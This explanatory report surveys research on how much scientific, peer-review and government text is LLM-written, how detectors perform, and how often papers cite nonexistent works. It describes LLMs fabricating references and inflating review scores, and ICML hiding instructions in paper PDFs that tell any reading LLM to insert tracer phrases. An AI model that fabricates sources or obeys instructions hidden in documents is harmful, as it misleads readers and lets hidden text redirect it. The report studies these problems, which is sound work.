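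The method's weak point is *Q*, because nobody knows which models scientists use or what they ask for. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams using mixture models on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got very different estimates, 18% and 35%. The 18% came from an earlier version of Liang and colleagues' work. The excess-word method avoids this problem because it needs no samples of LLM text, though it relies more on its forecast.

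### Judging one document at a time

Editors and officials usually want to know whether a particular document contains LLM text, which neither of these methods can determine. For that they need a classifier, a program trained on many examples to distinguish human text from LLM text. One of the best known is Pangram, a commercial product of Pangram Labs. It divides a document into overlapping passages of several hundred words and estimates the probability that each is AI-written.

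In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, the biologist Richard She (2026) ran Pangram on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, excluding the methods sections. It flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the papers from 2025, and in most of these the flagged text was confined to a few places. Only six of 5,077 papers appeared to be entirely AI-written.

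As a check, Richard She ran Pangram on 1,000 papers from 2021, and it flagged none of them. The false positive rate is therefore very probably below 0.3%, or about 15 papers in a sample of 5,077, which is too low to explain the 12.4%. He then removed a section from each of ten human-written papers and asked several LLMs to write a replacement. Pangram caught every replacement by three of the models, but it classed only seven of the ten abstracts by ChatGPT 5.1, which was new at the time, as fully AI-generated. A classifier can become less accurate whenever developers release a model with a new style, and they have released many since.

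Other classifiers have done much worse, especially with people writing in a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes an early test of seven detectors on essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English exam. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers. Part of the reason is that some detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its own tool had a significant gap between the two groups only for texts under 300 words. If so, the gap would not affect most reports, but it could affect short public comments.

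The choice of detector seems to affect the result more than anything else. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version edited by a native speaker. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The same edits raised a text's AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, an editing company with an interest in whether detectors flag professionally edited English.

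Pangram's later versions also have few false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a period when hardly any should have contained LLM text. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%. Pangram 4 was worse at detecting LLM text in languages other than English, missing 29% of it.

False positive rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a text. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both tools on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT and found that false positives were rare when only the "AI" label counted. Counting "mixed" as well made them much more common with Pangram but only slightly more common with GPTZero. When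 the researchers also accepted GPTZero's less confident verdicts, its false positives became about ten times as common. Detecting light AI editing therefore means accepting more false positives.

Even a modest error rate can make a screening programme unreliable. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 reports, 100 of them written by LLMs, with a detector that catches 70% of LLM text and wrongly flags 8% of human text. The detector will correctly flag 70 reports and wrongly flag 72, so about half of the flagged reports will be human-written. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human text, it would wrongly flag about one report.

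Richard She also found that Pangram flagged passages in 32% of papers from South Korea and 26% of those from China, against 7.4% from the United States. A bias against non-native writers could produce this pattern, but it should also have produced some flags among the 1,000 papers from 2021, and there were none. When he checked 18 more papers from the laboratories that produced the six papers that seemed wholly AI-written, Pangram classed only two of the 18 as fully human. Random errors would not cluster in a few laboratories, so the national differences are probably real, at least for text that people paste in with little editing.

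### Why 12%, 13.5% and 57% can all be right

The largest of the full-text studies, Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), covers 7.3 million articles published from 2020 to 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. Siler picked 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022 and measured how often each article used them. He estimates that LLMs influenced 12% of articles in 2023 and 57% in 2025. He counts any influence, from a slight effect on the wording to an LLM writing the entire article.

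| Study | Text | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siler | Full articles, many fields | 2023 | Unusually frequent marker words | 12% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Excess abstracts with a marker word | At least 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | Substantially altered sentences | 22.5% of sentences |
| Richard She | Biomedical papers without methods sections | 2025 | A passage that Pangram flags | 12.4% |
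| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | 2025 | Marker words as in papers that disclose LLM help | 54% |
| Siler | Full articles, many fields | 2025 | Unusually frequent marker words | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | Any excess of marker words | 77% |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the year they cover. Siler used the same method throughout, and his estimate rose from 12% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025, so a figure from 2023 was soon out of date.

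The 13.5% is low for its year because it is a minimum for abstracts alone. For 2024, Holzwarth and colleagues' tighter formula gives 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers, although their sample differs somewhat from the earlier one. Full papers give authors more places to use an LLM and LLMs more chances to use a marker word. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found "underscore" in about 20% of 2024 papers in PubMed Central, where they searched the full text. In Scopus, where they could search only titles, abstracts and keywords, the word appeared in no more than 4% of papers in any field.

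Pangram's figure of 12.4% is low for 2025 because it counts only passages that read as though an LLM wrote them, which may exclude a human paragraph with a few polished sentences. Richard She found hardly any flagged passages in papers from 2022 to 2024, although Kobak and colleagues found many excess words in papers from that period. Authors may have begun by using LLMs to polish their English and only later let them write whole paragraphs. Pangram may also have missed a lot of edited text, since the check with replaced sections tested only passages that an LLM had written in full. Richard She's sample also includes *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where Pangram flagged very little, which lowers the overall figure.

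Siler's 57% and Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% are harder to reconcile, since both concern full papers from the same year. Holzwarth and colleagues say that Siler's method undercounts. It compares how often articles used the marker words before and after LLMs arrived, and effectively assumes that human and LLM-assisted papers never use them at the same rate, but some papers lightly edited with an LLM look just like human ones. Holzwarth and colleagues' own estimate for full papers may be too high if papers have grown longer. Their 2025 estimate for fixed-length passages from discussion sections also happens to be 57%. The true share of biomedical papers with some LLM help in 2025 is probably between 57% and 77%.

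Surveys of researchers give a rough check on estimates made from the text itself. Holzwarth and colleagues list several from 2023 in which 20% to 27% of researchers said they used LLMs for various writing tasks. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% said they used them for writing help such as copyediting and translation. These percentages are not directly comparable with shares of papers, because respondents may underreport their use and a researcher who sometimes uses an LLM does not use it on every paper. But both measures rose at about the same time and to about the same level.

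None of the word-based estimates separates careful editing from wholesale generation. Andrew Gray of University College London, quoted in China Science Daily (王, 2026, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*), says this makes it hard for journals to screen out poor AI-generated papers, because papers that an LLM merely polished have similar features. Even if Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate were exactly right, it would not mean that AI wrote 89% of papers.

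### Do people now write like LLMs?

People who read a lot of LLM text may start to imitate it. If scientists now write "underscore" because they keep seeing it, a method that counts excess words will wrongly attribute some human-written sentences to LLMs. There is good evidence that this kind of imitation happens in speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common soon after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, those who had a short conversation with a chatbot went on to use its words themselves.

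Imitation is unlikely to explain most of the rise in marker words in research papers, though. Kousha and Thelwall found that these words now appear together far more often than they used to. In 2022, papers that used "underscore" were hardly more likely than others to use "pivotal" (a correlation of 0.03). By 2024, the correlation was 0.45. If people had been picking up individual words from their reading, each word would have become more common, but we would expect less overlap in the papers that used them. An LLM that rewrites a paper adds many of them at once. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because someone who reads LLM text all day might also pick up many of these words together.

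The differences between sections also fit direct LLM use better than imitation. Excess words are about twice as common in discussion sections as in methods sections, comparing passages of equal length. A scientist who had picked up these words from reading would presumably use them in both, although methods sections are formulaic and leave less room for them. Kobak and colleagues hypothesize that imitation has a much smaller and slower effect than editing with an LLM, but this becomes less safe to assume each year as people read more LLM text.

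Other authors are trying to avoid sounding like an LLM. According to Saad and Ting, the use of "delve" in astronomy papers has been falling since mid-2024, after the word became famous as a sign of ChatGPT, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. They estimate that LLM-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. A fixed list of words will therefore miss more and more LLM text, and tracking "delve" alone could wrongly suggest that scientists are giving up LLMs.

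Deleting words known as signs of LLM use does not remove all evidence of it. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 3,000 human-written passages with versions that an LLM had improved. The LLM versions had longer words and a less varied vocabulary, and they used certain sentence structures more often. Authors are less likely to notice and remove these features than the well-known words, but a classifier can detect them.

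Imitation makes the word-based estimates too high and avoidance makes them too low, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Saad and Ting estimated how many astronomy papers from 2025 contain LLM-assisted text under several assumptions about how astronomers would write today without LLMs. The estimate is 54% if vocabulary trends from before 2020 continued, and about 80% if human vocabulary stopped changing in 2020. Collecting more papers would not narrow that range, because nobody can observe how scientists would write today without LLMs.

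## Are peer reviews and official documents written with LLMs, and is such writing worse?

Many peer reviews and some official documents are written with LLMs. At one large AI conference, about a fifth of the reviews from late 2025 seem to be entirely LLM-written, and researchers have found signs of LLM text in the Chinese army's newspaper and in UN press releases. It is harder to say whether this writing is worse. LLM-assisted reviews tend to be longer, slightly more generous and more alike, but a large randomised trial found that letting reviewers use LLMs barely changed which papers a conference accepted.

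### How many reviews

Most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Outsiders can study its reviews because it publishes them for every paper, including rejected ones.

The first estimates come from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), which modelled the reviews from four AI conferences as a mixture of human and LLM text, a method some of the team later used on research papers. It estimated that LLMs had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference, and 10.6% at ICLR 2024. It found no significant sign of LLM use in reviews for the *Nature* journals. At the conferences, LLM text was more common in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and among reviewers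 who did not reply to author responses. This pattern seems more consistent with reviewers being short of time or unfamiliar with the subject than with reviewers using LLMs only to tidy their English.

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from the same ICLR. After subtracting the detector's false positive rate in earlier years, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. This estimate is higher than the 10.6% figure partly because it counts whole reviews rather than sentences. Almost half of the submitted papers received at least one AI-assisted review.

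Two years later the share was much larger. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram Labs' classifier labelled 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and more than half as showing some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs for spelling and grammar, but having one write the whole review could break its code of ethics.

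As a check, Pangram ran the classifier on reviews from 2022. It labelled about one human review in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated, so it rarely mistakes purely human writing for an LLM's. The check could not measure how often it mistakes LLM-polished human reviews for LLM-written ones, because hardly anyone polished reviews that way in 2022. Other detectors often make this mistake, so some of the 21% may be human reviews that an LLM heavily edited.

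### Scores and decisions

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 gave papers an average of 4.4 points, against roughly 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi concludes that reviewers were using LLMs to judge papers as well as to write the reviews, since an LLM that only reworded a reviewer's opinion would not change the score. The gap could also arise because reviewers who use LLMs are more lenient or review different papers.

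When Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. They then matched papers that had one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none and whose other scores were identical. Among borderline papers, those with the AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Neither comparison rules out that lenient reviewers are more likely to use an LLM.

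*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. The conference had one policy that banned any use of LLMs in reviewing and another that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors had agreed to the permissive policy for 16,877 papers, and the organisers moved a random tenth of those papers to the ban.

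The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversee reviewers rated them slightly higher (by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5). Adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage. The adjustment matters because an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 had found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded with no useful information.

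The trial tested policies, though, and many reviewers ignored them. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed 59% as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for papers under the permissive policy. The policies therefore changed how roughly a fifth of reviews were written, so any effect of LLMs on a review would appear in the trial at about a fifth of its real size. If using an LLM added 0.2 points to a review's score, the average would rise by only 0.04, too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably. The trial is good evidence that *allowing* limited LLM use does little harm to decisions, but much weaker evidence about reviews that an LLM wrote from start to finish.

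### What LLM reviews notice and miss

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) tested how models review papers without a human reviewer's help. They had GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, using the same versions that the human reviewers had read. Newer models have since replaced all three.

GPT-5, Llama and Qwen all rated the papers too highly. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from both Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 ranked the papers in a similar order to the humans (a correlation of 0.62), but the scores from Llama and Qwen had almost no relation to the human scores.

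GPT-5 did better at finding weaknesses. Its reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, whereas a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. But GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, against 454 for a human's, and its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms. Emi describes AI reviews as shallow nit-picking, but this test does not support that for GPT-5, which covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones. Authors who receive such a review still have to work out which of its several dozen criticisms matter.

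There is less evidence on whether LLMs catch errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. This shows that the human standard can be low, not that GPT-4 is a reliable checker. LLMs can also help when a person stays in charge. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback on their drafts revised them. Evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

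The most worrying result is that reviews of the same ICLR paper had more problems in common for the 2027 conference than for 2026. Having several reviews is useful largely because different readers notice different problems. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an LLM to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews. It measured overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the length of the shorter list, so if one reviewer raises five problems, another raises ten, and they have one in common, the overlap is 20%. The average overlap rose from 12.0% for 2026 to 21.3% for 2027. On average, a third review added 6.12 new problems to the other two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

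When a detector flagged both of two reviews of a paper as LLM text, their criticisms overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than those of two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Little of this difference comes from similar wording making criticisms easier to match. When Gusev had an LLM rewrite old human reviews while keeping their points, the overlap rose by less than one percentage point. Another study that Gusev cites found that LLM reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, which conferences often don't require reviewers to read. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms from the appendix rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in a year. Together these results suggest that LLMs now supply some of the criticisms in reviews as well as the wording.

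Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from an LLM and written them up themselves, or something else may have changed. People who rely on peer-reviewed work may be getting fewer than three independent opinions from three reviews. Gusev discloses that two LLMs, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote all of the paper's text and code.

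### What reviewers may do

In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 63 leading conferences on AI and language technology and 48 high-impact medical journals.

| Policy for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI use prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 | 1 |

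Medical journals are stricter, and their main concern is confidentiality. Of the 18 that allow some uses, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript to an AI tool. AI conferences that allow some uses mostly allow help with language. AAAI 2026, the one conference in the last row, gave every main-track paper one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones.

A ban on LLM use is hard to enforce. ICML hid instructions in the PDF of each paper under its ban, telling any LLM that read the file to include two phrases in its answer. The organisers chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, so a review that contained both had almost certainly involved an LLM. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers to the conference, and rejected 497 of those papers. But the method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted to using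 an LLM. Reviewers could avoid detection by deleting the phrases or pasting in only part of the paper. Readers therefore can't assume that a journal's reviewers complied with its ban.

### Ten streams of government documents

Governments seldom disclose which of their documents an LLM helped to write. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried to detect LLM use from the text itself. They collected 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, dated either 2021, when almost nobody used LLMs to write, or 2024 to April 2026. They ran each document through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and averaged the share of text it flagged for each source and year. For each average, they also calculated a range that probably contains the true value.

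In 2021 the averages were at or near zero everywhere. By 2026, four of the ten sources had averages clearly above zero:

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary only) | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology (work briefings) | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
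| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |

News from DARPA, the US military's research agency, averaged 8%, but this could be chance because there were only 13 documents from 2026. AI-related documents in the Federal Register averaged 1%. Documents from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy showed nothing, but there were only five that year.

Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that signs of AI writing are strongest in publications at some distance from policymaking in the US, but closer to it in China, where the internet regulator writes many of the AI rules. Their data support the claim about the US better than the claim about China. Official documents on AI from China's State Council and ministries averaged 1% or less, much like the Federal Register. The internet regulator also publishes news and commentary alongside binding rules, and one document that Pangram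 flagged in full was a commentary praising new measures to help foreign visitors use digital services. A simpler explanation that fits the results is that people in both countries use LLMs more for articles and briefings than for legal texts.

An average of 10% could come from a few essays that are almost entirely AI-generated or from many with a flagged paragraph. Pangram flagged 94% of one 2024 *Military Review* essay and none of a 2025 book review. The journal's contributors are mostly officers and defence researchers writing under their own names, so their essays are weak evidence of how the Army drafts its orders. The test also can't identify the model, separate drafting from editing, or show whether senior policymakers use LLMs. Pangram reports that its tool works well in Chinese, but few outsiders have checked, so comparisons between the two countries are risky. Pangram also paid for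 part of the study. Above all, the test measures only style, so a flagged briefing may be entirely accurate.

### Press releases

Companies' claims about their own products often reach journalists through press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture method to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from UN country teams. On Newswire, one of three distribution services studied, the estimated share of LLM text rose from about 2–3% before ChatGPT (presumably all false positives) to 24% by the end of 2023, and stayed there until the data ended in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which caters more to large companies, it levelled off at about 16%. The UN figure rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

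These estimates probably slightly overstate the amount of detectable LLM text. In tests on old UN press releases mixed with known amounts of LLM text, the method overestimated the LLM share by about three percentage points each time. Subtracting that leaves about 11% for the UN. However, the method misses LLM text that people have edited heavily. The plateau after 2023 may mean either that adoption stopped growing or that text from newer models became harder to detect.

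The public uses LLMs to write to government too. Liang and colleagues estimate that LLMs wrote or substantially altered about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by August 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9%) than in areas where more do (17.4%). This may be a benefit if LLMs help people with less education put their case to an agency.

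### When good prose stops being a good sign

None of these counts shows whether LLM-assisted documents are worse. The largest study of that question, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), analysed preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository for the social sciences and law. It classed a paper as LLM-assisted if the words in its abstract resembled those in abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten.

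They first asked whether authors became more productive after adopting LLMs. They dated each author's adoption from the first paper that their test flagged, and compared how many preprints adopters and similar non-adopters posted per month before and after that date. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The arXiv figure excludes the core AI fields, which were growing fast for other reasons.

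The rise may not be entirely due to LLMs. An author counts as an adopter only after posting a flagged paper, and someone having a productive year has more chances to post one. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found a rise under many versions of the analysis, but its size is uncertain.

The second result matters more to readers. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex each abstract was with a standard formula, the Flesch reading-ease score with its sign reversed:

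complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word is harder to read and scores about −12. The researchers then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of LLM help, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared in all three repositories, and when the researchers measured quality by reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024. It also held for promotional language. Publication within 18 months is a crude measure of merit, but the agreement with the ICLR scores makes it unlikely that slow journals alone explain the result.

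Polished technical prose used to take time and a good grasp of the subject, so it was weak evidence that the author had both. Suppose half of the reports that reach an official are sound, and that 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written report then has a 75% chance of being sound. If LLMs raise those shares to 90% and 80%, the chance drops to 53%, so good writing is almost no evidence that a report is sound.

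The official can't use the reversal either without knowing which reports are LLM-assisted. This is a bigger problem for policy readers than for specialists, who can judge the methods directly. The ICML and NeurIPS results suggest that length is no better a guide. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that relying on well-known authors and institutions instead would undo one of the main benefits of LLMs.

That benefit goes to people who write in a second language. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43.0% on arXiv and by about 89% on the other two repositories, compared with between 23.7% and 46.2% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are only a rough guide to someone's first language, but we would expect this gap if LLMs mainly make it easier to write in English. A reader who distrusts every paper with LLM-sounding prose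 will dismiss a lot of good work by people who did the research themselves and needed help only to describe it. Adopters also cited more books, newer work and less famous papers, so LLMs do not seem to have narrowed what they read, at least up to mid-2024.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their data show a correlation, which has several possible explanations. Authors with weak results or little time may rely more on LLMs, in which case their papers would have been weak anyway. LLMs also tend to make prose more complex, so the most complex LLM-assisted papers may just be the most heavily rewritten. Some reviewers may also mark a paper down because it sounds like an LLM wrote it. The same doubts apply to Emi's finding that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores. To find out whether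 LLMs make papers worse, researchers would have to assign LLM help to authors at random, as ICML did with its reviewers, and have experts judge the research without seeing the original prose.

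## How many references in research papers point to works that do not exist?

In most audited research archives, fewer than one reference in 200 points to a work that does not exist. But the share has grown quickly since mid-2024, and the two largest audits give rates for the same archive that differ by a factor of about 20. Fabricated references are easier to count than bad arguments because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, but a search can miss a real paper if the reference contains a typing error, the title was translated, or no database covers the journal. Much of an auditor's work is ruling out such mistakes.

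### Matching 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers are preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest are a random 10% of recent journal articles in PubMed Central's open-access subset.

They extracted the title of each cited work and dropped the 18.2% of references that had none. They then searched for each title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large public databases of research papers. A title matched if it differed from a recorded one by at most three characters or about a tenth of the text, or if one title was the other plus extra text, such as a subtitle. This step matched 95.1% of the references.

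Most of the other 4.9% were not fabricated either. Some were news articles or reports, which the databases cover poorly, and in others the software had mistaken something else, such as a journal name, for the title. Zhao and colleagues used the model GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic references and extract the titles again, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then searched for the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar listed the work itself or if at least three records there cited it. They required three because invented works now sometimes get a Google Scholar entry.

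Some real works stay unmatched even after all this, so the last step subtracts the baseline rate. Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression:

*U* = *α* + *γ*(venue) + *ε*(month) + error

Here *U* is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The term *γ* allows for journals whose papers are always hard to find, and *ε* is the rise in the unmatched share since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only that rise counts as fabricated. For example, if the unmatched share rose from 0.2% in November 2022 to 0.6% now, 0.4% of references would be fabricated, or about two-thirds of today's unmatched ones. The method can't identify which ones.

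The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors have stayed at their 2022 level. If the databases had become slower to add new papers, the estimate would be too high. To check the estimate, eight students searched the web, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. In all four archives, the share they judged non-existent was within roughly ten percentage points of the regression's estimate, so a large error is unlikely. References with a real title but invented authors pass every step, which biases the estimate downward.

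### Rates in four archives

| Archive | Main content | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computer science preprints | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science and law preprints | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives for all of 2025. Their data stop in August, so they projected the last four months from a fitted growth curve.

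The SSRN rate is the least certain. Dividing the number of fabricated references by the rate gives a total of only about 40,000 references for that month, well below SSRN's monthly average, so the mix of papers may have changed. The researchers still found a steep rise when they kept only papers on social science topics. The social sciences and computer science, which people who write about AI policy draw on heavily, had markedly higher rates than other fields.

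Most of the increase comes from many papers with a few unmatched references each, not from a few careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. The typical affected paper therefore has one or two bad references among dozens of good ones, and a reader who spot-checks five references will probably find nothing wrong.

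The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year after many researchers started using LLMs for their prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers first used LLMs for wording and only began using them to find sources once the tools could search the web and compile literature reviews. Journals take months to publish a paper, but this delay can't be the main reason for the lag, because the rise came at the same time on preprint servers, which post papers within days.

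Fabricated references were also more common in arXiv subfields with more LLM-assisted text (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers whose abstracts looked more LLM-written. This is consistent with LLMs causing most of the rise, but it can't show where any particular reference came from.

Papers that cite nonexistent works tend to have less experienced authors. Before 2023, their last authors had published fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers: 62% fewer on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of nonexistent references than papers by large teams. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and in a small team fewer people read the reference list. By 2025 the same authors were publishing almost as much as their peers, so the people most prone to this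 error now produce many more papers than before.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected these papers for other faults that tend to accompany fabricated references. But an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still got past moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

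For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, the researchers checked the published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after peer review and editing. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they did not check references thoroughly, which may be one reason so many fabricated references remain.

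The 85.3% describes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it excludes manuscripts that editors rejected because of their references. There are signs that such rejections are common. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, spoke to an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month over fake references. Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker to publishers, told them that the checker flags roughly ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Journals may therefore stop many fabricated references by rejecting whole manuscripts, while rarely removing any from the papers they accept. A rejected author can still submit the same manuscript elsewhere.

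A journal's standing is a weak guide to how often its papers cite works that do not exist. Among PubMed Central journals, Zhao and colleagues found the highest rate of fabricated references in the tenth with the lowest citation impact and the lowest rate in the tenth with the highest impact. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### Two answers for the same archive

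*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reported a much lower rate for the open-access part of PubMed Central. The team examined 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists.

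For each reference, they compared the cited title with the title registered under that number. Where the titles differed, a set of filters and an LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out harmless differences such as shortened titles. They then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of the four. Three reviewers checked 500 of the system's decisions and found that 91% of the references it had flagged as fabricated were fabricated.

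The audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 only one paper in 2,828 had any. By 2025 the share was one in 458, and for papers from early 2026 (up to 18 February) it was one in 277. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. This number is higher than the number of papers affected because some papers have several fabricated references.

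Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper (97.1 million divided by 2.47 million), or about 390,000 per 10,000 papers. If 51.3 of those are fabricated, the rate is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025. The totals differ even more. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central in a single month, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years.

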